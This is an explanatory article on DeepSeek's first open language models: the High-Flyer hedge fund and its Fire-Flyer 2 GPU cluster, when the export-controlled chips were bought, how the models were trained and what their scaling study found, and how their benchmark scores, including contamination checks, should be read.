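# DeepSeek LLM 67B and DeepSeekMoE: the first open models from High-Flyer's AI lab

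## Who built these models, and on what computers?

The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. DeepSeek released DeepSeek Coder, a family of models for writing computer code, on 2 November 2023, and its first general-purpose language models, DeepSeek LLM 7B and DeepSeek LLM 67B, on 29 November. In January 2024 it published DeepSeekMoE, a design in which only a small part of the model runs for each piece of text. Even in September 2024, few people in the West apart from AI specialists had heard of the company, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in March 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had become a global sensation.

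A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is often a word or part of a word. Training improves these predictions by adjusting numbers called parameters. "67B" means 67 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest model of 2026, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts the next token and may continue a question instead of answering it. Further training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users. DeepSeek released both kinds with open weights, which means anyone could download the trained parameters, subject to a licence, but it kept the training data private. The 7B and 67B are dense models, which use all their parameters to process every token.

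Researchers measure the work of training in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For a dense model there is a handy rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from two passes over each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter. The rule leaves out some of the work the model does to relate tokens to one another, so it gives only an estimate. DeepSeek trained the 67B model on 2 trillion tokens, and 6 × 67 billion × 2 trillion comes to about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs.

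### From trading to language models

Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that uses computer models to choose its trades, in February 2016. According to the company's timeline, a deep-learning model first generated a stock position on 21 October 2016. Until then, the fund had used linear models and older kinds of machine learning, mostly on ordinary processors. By the end of 2017, almost all its strategies used AI, and the models had become too demanding for a single machine.

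The fund built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 1, which started with 500 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI training. A later entry lists 1,100 accelerator cards and a total investment of about 200 million yuan. High-Flyer retired the cluster after 18 months and replaced it with Fire-Flyer 2, which cost one billion yuan, or roughly $150 million.

Trading left some of this capacity unused. In April 2022 *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a short guide on High-Flyer's blog, invited outsiders to apply for accounts on Fire-Flyer 2. High-Flyer later reported that 27% of one year's computing, that would otherwise have been idle, had gone to research support. The blog also shows an early interest in language models. In December 2022, four months before High-Flyer publicly announced that it was entering the field, *haiscale* (小杞, 2022) presented the fund's tools for spreading the training of a model over many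 chips, with speed tests on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI.

In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would start a lab to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Most accounts date the announcement to 14 April, but the Chinese business publication that interviewed Liang the next month gives 11 April. On 17 July, the fund spun the lab off as a separate company, DeepSeek.

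The name was in use by May. In a translation of that interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang explained that the large models needed a new company because they had no direct connection with quantitative trading or finance. He also told 36Kr, which published the interview, that he "wouldn't be able to find a commercial reason" for founding DeepSeek, because basic research returns so little of its cost. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes this remark and Liang's statement that most core technical posts were filled by people who had graduated within the past year or two.

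Liang was recruiting researchers, so he had reason to talk this way, but DeepSeek's early financing fits what he said. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reported, in its introduction to a later interview, that in 2024 High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding and DeepSeek had no plans to raise more. DeepSeek first took outside investment in May 2026, in a round that raised $7 billion.

### How Fire-Flyer 2 works

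The fullest description of the cluster is *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), written by the people who built it. It describes 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with 40 gigabytes of memory, in about 1,250 nodes, which are servers with eight chips each.

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. One is a module for a special circuit board, on which fast links called NVLink join all eight chips in a server; Nvidia's own machine of this type is the DGX-A100. High-Flyer bought the other form, a card for the standard PCIe slots of an ordinary server. PCIe cards are cheaper and use less power, but data moving between them has to take a slower route through the server's main processor. An and colleagues compared the two designs:

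| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix speed per chip, 16-bit (trillion FLOPs a second) | 220 | 263 |
| Relative price of a node | 60% | 100% |
| Power per node (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network adapters per node | 1 | 9 |
| Switches for a cluster of 10,000 chips | 122 | 1,320 |

High-Flyer got about 83% of the DGX's speed for 60% of the price per node. It also claims that the whole cluster cost half as much, with the extra saving coming from the network. But its estimate for the DGX version includes a network with ten times as many switches, and another buyer might have spent less on that too. The 83% covers only matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that dominates training. It leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from one another, which was the weak point of the cheaper design.

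High-Flyer's engineers dealt with much of that weakness in software. When many chips train copies of one model on different data, they have to add up their corrections after every step so that the copies stay identical. Nvidia's standard library can do this by passing the data around a ring of chips, and on High-Flyer's servers all that traffic had to squeeze through the PCIe connections. The fund's replacement, HFReduce, works differently:

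- Each chip copies its corrections into the server's main memory.
- The main processor adds the eight sets together.
- The servers exchange their sums with one another over the network.
- The main processor sends the final total back to the chips.

So each chip sends its data once and receives it back once, and can keep calculating meanwhile. In tests on 16 to 1,440 chips, HFReduce moved data between servers at 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's library.

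High-Flyer also compromised on the network. It split the cluster into two zones of about 600 nodes each, with a limited number of connections between them, because a single network would have needed another layer of switches. The scheduling software lets at most one job at a time run across both zones, so a job can use all 10,000 chips, but most jobs have to fit inside one zone of about 4,800.

An and colleagues explain that PCIe cards were sufficient in 2021 because popular models had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. Language models need far more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 67B model fills 134 gigabytes, which is more than three of these cards can hold. Training usually takes about eight times as much memory because the program stores additional numbers for every parameter. The model therefore has to be split across dozens of chips, which exchange data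 constantly.

The designers had left room for NVLink bridges, which connect the cards in pairs at 600 gigabytes a second, and the engineers fitted them when language models arrived. All other traffic still uses the slower connection.

In tests on the upgraded machine, going from 40 chips to 320 kept 93% of the ideal speed-up for DeepSeekMoE 16B, the first full-sized model of that design, and going to 640 kept 76%. For LLaMA-13B, a dense model from Meta, the reported figure is 91% when going from 64 chips to 512, but the reported step times (64.1 and 9.7 seconds) work out at about 82%. By either figure, the cluster could train language models on several hundred chips at once without much waste.

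### When High-Flyer got its chips

Many accounts of DeepSeek start with a stockpile of 10,000 A100s that Liang bought before the United States restricted their export. The US Commerce Department introduced its controls in October 2022. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, summarizes them as a ban on exporting to China any AI chip equal to the A100 or better. An and colleagues place the construction of Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, before the controls, so the story holds if judged only by those two dates.

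In a 2022 account of its software, High-Flyer put the cluster at 5,000 A100s in 625 nodes, exactly half the later figure. An entry in the company timeline helps explain the gap. It describes an expansion of Fire-Flyer 2 beyond the limits of "Phase I" that doubled its computing capacity. The entry also lists the 221 million yuan that High-Flyer gave to charity in 2022, which suggests the expansion happened that year. The fund probably installed about 5,000 chips in 2021 and about 5,000 more during 2022, the year the controls arrived.

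High-Flyer's figures suggest that at least some of the second batch of 5,000 chips were running before the controls came in on 7 October. The entry gives the cluster's total use for the year as 56.74 million GPU hours. Five thousand chips running day and night for a year supply 43.8 million, and another 5,000 started on 7 October could have added at most 10.3 million, for a total of only 54.1 million. So if the entry counts the same chips, more than 5,000 must have been in use before the controls. If the number doubled in one step, the 96% occupancy that High-Flyer reports would put the doubling around the end of August. This calculation can't show whether the last few thousand arrived before the controls. Chips can also sit in a warehouse for months before they are used, so High-Flyer may have bought them much earlier.

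The timeline gives no purchase dates. The claim that High-Flyer acquired all 10,000 chips before the controls comes from Liang's May 2023 interview, and later writers have mostly repeated it. WIRED first described the stockpile as 10,000 H100s, a newer and much faster chip, then corrected the article to say the chips were "believed to be" A100s. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek may owe some of its efficiency to the computing power it had before the controls, and also refers to Liang. These reports add little independent evidence. Liang's account is plausible, and High-Flyer's own numbers support much of it, but no public record of the purchases confirms or refutes it.

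DeepSeek also had chips newer than the A100, so it is unclear which ones trained the first models. The DeepSeekMoE paper of January 2024 says the experiments ran on clusters of A100s or H800s. The A100 servers it describes, with chips joined in pairs by NVLink bridges, match Fire-Flyer 2. Nvidia introduced the H800 in March 2023 as a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to stay within the 2022 limits. It was less powerful than the H100s on sale in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, and the new limits covered the H800. Tech Policy Press's *Closing the Loopholes* places that update between the original controls and a further set in December 2024.

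Chinese companies could therefore buy H800s legally for about seven months, and DeepSeek was founded midway through that period. High-Flyer's stockpile of chips explains how a hedge fund could enter the field so quickly, but it does not fully account for the models.

It also did not free DeepSeek from the export controls for long. In 2024 Liang told 36Kr that the company's problem had "never been funding, but the export control on advanced chips". By September 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly planning a data centre with 160,000 chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

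### How long would the 67B model take to train?

This example uses the rule for training compute to illustrate the scale of the work, not to describe the actual run. Chips never sustain their benchmark speed throughout a training run, so it assumes that each A100 manages 110 trillion FLOPs a second, half of the 220 trillion that An and colleagues measured. Ten thousand chips would then deliver 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs a second and finish the 8 × 10²³ FLOPs in about 8.5 days. A thousand chips, a more realistic number on a shared cluster, would need about 85 days. Either way, training would use about 2 million chip-hours, less than 4% of what Fire-Flyer 2 supplied in the year of its expansion.

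In their paper on DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, DeepSeek's researchers report that training the 67B model took 300,600 GPU hours on the newer H800 chips for every trillion tokens. At that rate, two trillion tokens would take about 600,000 GPU hours, or 25 days on a thousand chips. The figure comes from a comparison of the computing time used in training, so it doesn't prove that the original run used H800s, but it makes it more likely that at least some of the run did.

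The final run was well within the company's means on either kind of chip, but it was only part of the computing that DeepSeek needed. RAND compares training a model to a chemical experiment, in which researchers try many mixtures before they settle on a formula and discard the failures. A lab with its own cluster can run many experiments that fail, and DeepSeek used part of its computing on small trial models before it committed to the large one.

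## How was DeepSeek LLM designed and trained, and what was its scaling study for?

DeepSeek borrowed the design of its first language models and used small trial models mainly to decide how to train them. Both sizes use the same architecture as Llama, Meta's family of open models, according to the release's repository page (DeepSeek, 2023). DeepSeek trained the 67B from scratch, according to its model card, so the model uses Llama's design but not its parameters. Llama is a transformer, a stack of layers that each have two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters.

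The 2 trillion training tokens were in English and Chinese and came from web pages, mathematics, code, books and material that DeepSeek collected itself. The company started from two public recipes for cleaning web text, RefinedWeb and CCNet. It then filtered out poor pages using fixed rules and models, and removed duplicate documents and repeated strings. It said it also removed everything that contained personal information or was under copyright. That would be very difficult for a collection of this size that includes books, and nobody outside the company can check it because the data is private. DeepSeek published snapshots of both base models from different points in training.

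### How grouped-query attention saves memory

The 7B model uses multi-head attention, and the 67B uses a newer variant called grouped-query attention. Both models compute three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. They compare the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then mix those tokens' values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. Multi-head attention does this many times in parallel, with separate queries, keys and values for each "head".

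The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes, so the software stores them in a cache instead of computing them again. For each token of text, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the two stands for one key and one value. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. Grouped-query attention keeps all the query heads but makes each group of them share one key head and one value head. If eight query heads share, for example, the cache shrinks to an eighth.

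Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, measured the effect on T5-XXL, an older Google model. With ordinary attention, it took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 on a set of summarization, translation and question-answering tests. With eight groups, it took 0.28 seconds and averaged 47.1. With a single key-value head for the whole layer, it took 0.24 seconds, but the average fell to 46.6. The team made both modified versions by changing the attention in a trained model and then training it briefly, and T5 has a different overall structure from Llama. The results are therefore good evidence that sharing key-value heads saves time, but weaker evidence about quality in a model like the 67B, which had grouped queries from the start.

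Memory was still tight when DeepSeek tested the 67B on eight A100s with 40 gigabytes each. A 256-token text needed about 17 gigabytes per chip, nearly all of it for the parameters. A 4,096-token text, the longest the model was built for, needed 33 gigabytes per chip, and two such texts did not fit. These peaks include temporary working memory, so they don't show the size of the cache alone. Grouped-query attention has since become the usual choice in language models, according to *HydraHead* (2026).

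### The stepped learning-rate schedule

The batch size is the amount of text the model processes in each training step, and the learning rate controls how much that step adjusts the parameters. DeepSeek published both settings, and VentureBeat quoted them in its report on the release. The token and step counts below are derived from these settings.

| | 7B | 67B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in sequences of 4,096 tokens | 2,304 | 4,608 |
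| Batch size, in tokens | 9.4 million | 18.9 million |
| Maximum learning rate | 0.00042 | 0.00032 |
| Steps needed for 2 trillion tokens | 212,000 | 106,000 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 286 | 30 |

The learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 2,000 steps, which were less than 2% of either run. It stayed there until the model had seen 1.6 trillion tokens, then dropped to 31.6% of the maximum, and dropped again to 10% at 1.8 trillion tokens. Each drop divided the rate by about the square root of ten. Large adjustments to the model's weights speed up early training, but they need to be smaller near the end for the weights to settle.

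Many labs instead used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly to its minimum at the last step. The rate at every point therefore depends on the planned length of the run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a cosine schedule works best when its length roughly matches the number of training tokens.

That makes it awkward to continue a finished run. If a cosine schedule ends at 10% of the maximum learning rate, a run planned for 2 trillion tokens is down to about 19% of the maximum after 1.6 trillion, while a run planned for 4 trillion is still at about 69%. A lab that decides late to double the data has already trained its model through most of the wrong schedule. With DeepSeek's schedule, the first 1.6 trillion tokens are the same in both cases, so the lab can go back to the snapshot from that point, continue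 at the full rate and repeat only the final drops. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) lists DeepSeek's schedule among several that avoid fixing the number of steps in advance.

This also reduces the compute needed for experiments. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant until the last fifth of each run, then lowered it. They wanted results at nine lengths between 6 and 300 billion tokens. Nine separate runs would take 818 billion tokens, but one long run with nine short endings, in which the rate is lowered, takes about 404 billion. This agrees with their estimate that the method halves the compute. The endings are still needed, because Porian and colleagues found that a constant rate throughout gives clearly worse models than a cosine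 schedule.

### What the scaling study had to decide

A lab can afford only one full training run of its largest model, so it tunes small models and extrapolates from the results. A formula fitted for this purpose is called a scaling law. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which a quantity grows in proportion to compute raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, 100 times the compute calls for 10 times the quantity.

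DeepSeek studied how batch size and learning rate should change as compute grows, and how to divide the compute between a larger model and more data.

The published settings illustrate the first. Both models saw 2 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule the 67B took 67/7, or about 9.6, times the compute of the 7B. Its batch was twice as large and its learning rate was 76% as high, which gives

batch-size exponent = log(4,608 / 2,304) / log(9.6) ≈ 0.31

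learning-rate exponent = log(3.2 / 4.2) / log(9.6) ≈ −0.12

A power law passes exactly through any two points, so this pair can illustrate one but can't establish it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, give the rule that DeepSeek fitted to its small models, with C for compute in FLOPs:

batch size in tokens = 0.292 × C^0.3271

learning rate = 0.3188 × C^−0.125

The rule gives a batch size of 9.2 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00043 for the 7B, and 19.3 million tokens and 0.00033 for the 67B. All four numbers are within 4% of what DeepSeek used, so the company almost certainly took its settings from the rule. DeepSeek did not report training either model with other settings, so the two models can't be used to test the rule.

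### How to divide compute between model size and data

Two earlier studies had given conflicting answers to the second question. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most new compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each becoming about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

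Porian and colleagues worked out why the two disagreed. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, first copying Kaplan's setup and then changing one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size after each change. An exponent of 0.5 means that, as compute increases, model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
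|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate by model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after. The discrepancy had mostly mundane causes. The last layer accounts for a large share of the computation in a tiny model and little in a big one, so ignoring it distorts the comparison. Kaplan's fixed warm-up was so long that small models needed extra data to get through it, and a fixed batch size left them with only a few hundred training steps. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent very little, although Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the decay for the discrepancy.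 The exponent in the last row is about 0.5 without any decay.

The last correction shows why a lab has to answer the first of DeepSeek's two questions before it can trust its answer to the second. If the small models in a study have poor settings and the larger ones have good settings, size looks more valuable than it is. Porian and colleagues say DeepSeek inspired their method of tuning by scale. Their batch sizes came within 60% of DeepSeek's rule, but their learning rates differed from it by a factor of two to three.

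DeepSeek's scaling exponents were close to Hoffmann's. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) gives DeepSeek's exponent for data as 0.475, which leaves about 0.525 for model size. On OpenWebText2, however, DeepSeek found 0.578 for model size and attributed this to the better quality of the text, reasoning that the better the data, the more compute should go to a larger model. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, because OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens, and that this raised the exponent. Their explanation seems at least as likely as DeepSeek's, but the question is unsettled.

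DeepSeek did not strictly apply the findings of its scaling study to the models it released. Hoffmann's result is usually read as about 20 training tokens per parameter. With the 67B's compute, that would mean a model of about 82 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, so the 67B is fairly close. The 7B, at 286 tokens per parameter, is far from it. Training a small model for that long uses training compute inefficiently, but the model takes little compute to run, which can matter more when many people will download it.

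### Later tests of DeepSeek's settings

The most direct test of the batch-size and learning-rate rule comes from Li and colleagues, at the Chinese AI company StepFun and Fudan University. They trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million GPU hours on H800 chips, and fitted what they call the Step Law, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

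They then trained 120 versions of a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, each with a different combination of settings. The loss, or prediction error, was 0.93% higher with DeepSeek's rule than with the best combination, and 0.09% higher with the Step Law. On MoE models, DeepSeek's gap from the best result was more than four times the Step Law's.

The test was somewhat unfair to DeepSeek because Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate to the same very small value at the end of every run, while DeepSeek's schedule ends at a tenth of the maximum. In a separate experiment, they found that the best maximum is lower when the rate ends at a tenth of it. For the billion-parameter model, DeepSeek's rule gives a maximum of about 0.0008, half of what the Step Law gives, and the difference in schedules probably explains at least part of that gap.

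A more basic objection is that compute may be the wrong quantity for predicting the best batch size. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, fitted scaling laws to hundreds of models and found that the best batch size grows as roughly the 0.38 power of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. The best batch size still rises with compute if every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, because data and compute then grow together. DeepSeek's researchers had already noticed that the best settings varied slightly between models with equal compute but different splits between model size and data.

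The 7B and 67B show what is at stake, because they had the same data and very different sizes. The rules disagree about how the settings should change from the smaller to the larger:

| Source | Change in batch size | Change in learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's actual settings | × 2.0 | × 0.76 |
| Li and colleagues | none | × 0.20 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | none | not fitted |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | × 1.4 | × 0.39 |

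The Step Law would give both models a batch of about 6 million tokens, a third of what DeepSeek used for the 67B. A larger batch takes more data to reach the same loss but needs fewer steps, so a lab with many chips can finish sooner. At the *critical* batch size, training needs twice the minimum data, and beyond it larger batches save little time. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size also grows with the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.46. Across a range of modern model sizes, DeepSeek's rule mostly gives batches between the best size and the critical one, which is a sensible choice.

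These comparisons also extrapolate the newer laws a long way. The largest model in Ajroldi's study had 1.7 billion parameters and was kept out of the fitting. The study's predictions for that model missed the best measured learning rate by 37% on average and the best batch size by 22%. Schaipp reanalysed StepFun's runs and found that the batch-size exponent dropped from 0.584 to 0.468 when he left out the longest run for each model size. A law that shifts this much can't precisely determine the best settings for the 67B. Li and colleagues did find that the loss changes little near the best settings, so DeepSeek's choices probably raised the 67B's loss only slightly, though no one has retrained it to measure the difference.

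Researchers still use both approaches in 2026. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) fits batch size and learning rate to compute, as DeepSeek did, and uses every run whose loss is within 0.25% of the lowest, a criterion from DeepSeek's study. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fits them to model size and tokens, using models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters. The resulting formula depends strongly on the text used to measure the loss. At a batch of 33 million tokens, it gives a learning rate of 0.00051, while the rule for another recent model, Laguna, gives about 0.00032 after a rough adjustment for the difference in schedules.

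## How good was DeepSeek LLM 67B, and how was it received?

DeepSeek compared the 67B mainly with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023. It claimed that its base model was better at reasoning, code, mathematics and Chinese, and the test results it published with the models support this.

| Test | Task | Llama 2 70B base | DeepSeek 67B base | DeepSeek 67B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 69.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
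| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 62.9 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 58.4 | 63.4 | 84.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 28.7 | 42.7 | 73.8 |
| C-Eval | Multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese | 51.4 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions without options | 79.5 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

VentureBeat pointed out at the time that Llama's base model scored higher than DeepSeek's only on TriviaQA. The two tied at 84.0 on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage.

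The comparison with Llama 2 was fair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Llama 2 70B took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, almost exactly as many as the 67B, and both models were trained on the same number of tokens. Since the training runs were about the same size, DeepSeek's lead most likely came from a different mix of text, which would fit a small lead in general knowledge and a large one in code and Chinese. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, DeepSeek's base model solved 70 and Llama 2 solved 47. The lead in Chinese is the least surprising, since Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on English. It was widest on ChineseQA, at 87.6 to 50.2, but DeepSeek wrote that test.

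DeepSeek ran the tests on its own private software, and warned that the downloadable versions of the models might score slightly differently.

### Chat training and exam practice

Chat training added 21 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and 31 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but hardly changed the scores on MMLU and C-Eval. Those two are multiple-choice exams that depend largely on facts, and a model learns most of its facts in pretraining, from trillions of tokens. Math and programming problems also depend on how the model sets out its answer. Chat training can teach it to work in steps and to return a complete function, and probably included many math and programming problems.

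The 7B model gained even more, rising from 17.4 to 62.6 on GSM8K, almost level with the 67B base model. A model with a tenth of the parameters is unlikely to have become as good at mathematics in general, so much of its score probably came from practice on this type of problem. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, even the 67B chat model scored only 32.6. DeepSeek also tested the base and chat models differently on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt for the base models and none for the chat models.

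DeepSeek directly measured how practice affects scores on multiple-choice tests. It added 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions from the web to the training of the 7B chat model, after removing any that also appeared in C-Eval's validation set or the test set of CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart to MMLU.

| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 49.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| 7B chat with the extra questions | 60.9 | 71.3 | 73.8 |
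| 67B chat | 71.1 | 65.2 | 67.8 |

After training on the extra questions, the 7B beat the 67B on both Chinese tests. It also gained 11.5 points on MMLU, even though that test is in English and the new questions were in Chinese, so some of the improvement probably came from getting better at choosing between lettered options. The model did no better than before on knowledge tests in other formats.

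Training on multiple-choice questions raised the 7B model's C-Eval score by 24 points, but DeepSeek concluded that it would lead to "overfitting on benchmarks", meaning higher scores without wider ability. It left the questions out of the released models' training, even though they would have raised scores. The experiment is also a reason to be careful with any comparison on these tests, including DeepSeek's own, because its 67B base model led Llama 2 on C-Eval by 15 points, less than the 7B had gained from practice alone.

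### Tests with new questions

By November 2023, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval had been on the web for at least two years, so their questions could easily have ended up in the training text. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a model might remember the answers. Outsiders can't search DeepSeek's training data for test questions because the data is private. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives the company zero both for disclosing its public datasets and for disclosing how it collects web pages. DeepSeek tried to address contamination by testing its chat model on three sets of newer questions.

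One was the Hungarian national school-leaving exam in mathematics, which Elon Musk's company xAI had already used to test its Grok-1 model. People marked the answers to the exam's 33 problems by hand, following the official solutions, and the 67B scored 65. DeepSeek later corrected its marking by leaving out the lowest of the scores for questions 16, 17 and 18, which brought it closer to the real exam, where candidates have to answer only two of those three. The correction doesn't seem to have changed the headline score, which was 65 both in Analytics India Magazine's launch coverage and on DeepSeek's page in 2025.

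The exam is only slightly better protected than GSM8K against leaking into the training data. A new exam is safe only if it appeared after the lab finished collecting its training text, and DeepSeek's release page gives no cut-off date. The exam also has only 33 problems, so a few lucky answers or generous marks can shift the result.

DeepSeek also tested with a set of about 500 prompts that Google had published on 15 November, two weeks before the models came out. Each prompt contains at least one of 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. DeepSeek counted a prompt as passed only if the model followed every instruction in it, but allowed small formatting errors. The prompts were almost certainly too new to be in the base model's training text. However, they measure whether a model follows instructions, which a lab can train for without seeing the prompts,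 and they reveal little about its knowledge or reasoning.

For code, DeepSeek collected 126 problems from contests that the programming site LeetCode held between July and November 2023. A solution counted only if it passed every test case, and each problem had more than 20. The selection looks honest, because the period's 32 contests would have had 128 problems at the usual four each, and DeepSeek used nearly all of them. DeepSeek also plotted every model's LeetCode score against its score on the older HumanEval problems. A model that had memorized HumanEval would do well on it and badly on the new problems, so the chart could expose contamination in rival models as well as in DeepSeek's. This was the best designed of the three tests. Its main weaknesses are that new contest problems often resemble old ones, and that people post solutions online soon after each contest, so the July problems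 were more likely than the November ones to be in training data.

### What outsiders measured

Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which put every model through the same six tests. The base model averaged 69.38, according to the results on DeepSeek's model card, and the chat model averaged 71.79, according to DeepSeek's card for that version. DeepSeek's own results include three of the six tests. It reported HellaSwag only for the base models, but MMLU and GSM8K for the chat models too:

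| Test and model | DeepSeek's score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base | 71.3 (5 examples) | 71.78 (5 examples) |
| MMLU, chat | 71.1 (none) | 72.42 (5 examples) |
| GSM8K, base | 63.4 (8 examples) | 56.71 (5 examples) |
| GSM8K, chat | 84.1 (none) | 63.68 (5 examples) |

The MMLU scores agree closely, which is good evidence that DeepSeek reported them fairly. The GSM8K scores differ by 20 points, which is too much to be chance on a test with more than 1,300 problems.

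Differences in the test conditions can probably explain the gap between DeepSeek's scores and the leaderboard's. DeepSeek used eight worked examples where the leaderboard used five. These examples show a model how much reasoning to write and how to finish, which matters especially for a base model. The marking program also has to find the final number in the output, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. DeepSeek trained the chat model on conversations with a label before each turn, so that model may perform worse when a test program gives it a plain list of solved problems.

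The scores alone can't separate these causes, but they show that the effect of chat training on mathematics depends heavily on the test. The gain was 21 points in DeepSeek's results and 7 on the leaderboard. DeepSeek's 56.71 on the leaderboard and Llama 2's 58.4 in DeepSeek's table come from different set-ups, so comparing them doesn't show that Llama 2 was better.

Epoch AI later ran the chat model on GPQA Diamond, which consists of very hard science questions with four options each. The 67B got 21%, Llama 2 70B got 25% and GPT-4 got 33%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 70% in September 2024. Guessing would give about 25%, so the test was too hard to rank the 67B against Llama 2. Scores below that suggest that a model often failed to end its answer with a letter in the required format. Yi-1.5-34B, a newer Chinese model, got only 6%, which is hard to explain any other way.

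Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives Llama 2 70B a score of 113.5 and Yi-34B 117.3 but lists DeepSeek LLM 67B without a score, so it doesn't settle the comparison either.

Benchmarks like these can also miss what users care about. LMSYS, a research group, made this argument about MMLU in particular in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), posted on 7 December. The group ran a site where people compared the answers of two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better one. By then it had added more than 45 models and collected over 130,000 votes. LMSYS named Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat as the best open models, but DeepSeek's chat model had been out for only eight days, so the ranking is little evidence of its quality.

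### Reception in 2023

DeepSeek released the models in the week of ChatGPT's first anniversary, along with DeepSeek Chat, a standalone chatbot that ran the 67B model. VentureBeat presented the release as a Chinese challenge to ChatGPT and, like other outlets, relied on DeepSeek's own figures. Analytics India Magazine wrote of the model's "supremacy over LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5, and Claude-2 in various metrics". VentureBeat was more measured, reporting that the chat model scored below GPT-4 and Claude 2 on GSM8K.

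Some of the coverage also misunderstood the tests. VentureBeat gave HumanEval and GSM8K as examples of "never-seen-before" tests, although both were old and public. McKay wrote in *Chinese Startup DeepSeek Unveils Impressive New Open Source AI Models* that the model scored 84.1 on GSM8K "without any fine-tuning", but that score came from the fine-tuned chat model, tested without worked examples. The early press is therefore good evidence that people noticed the model, but not that the model was good.

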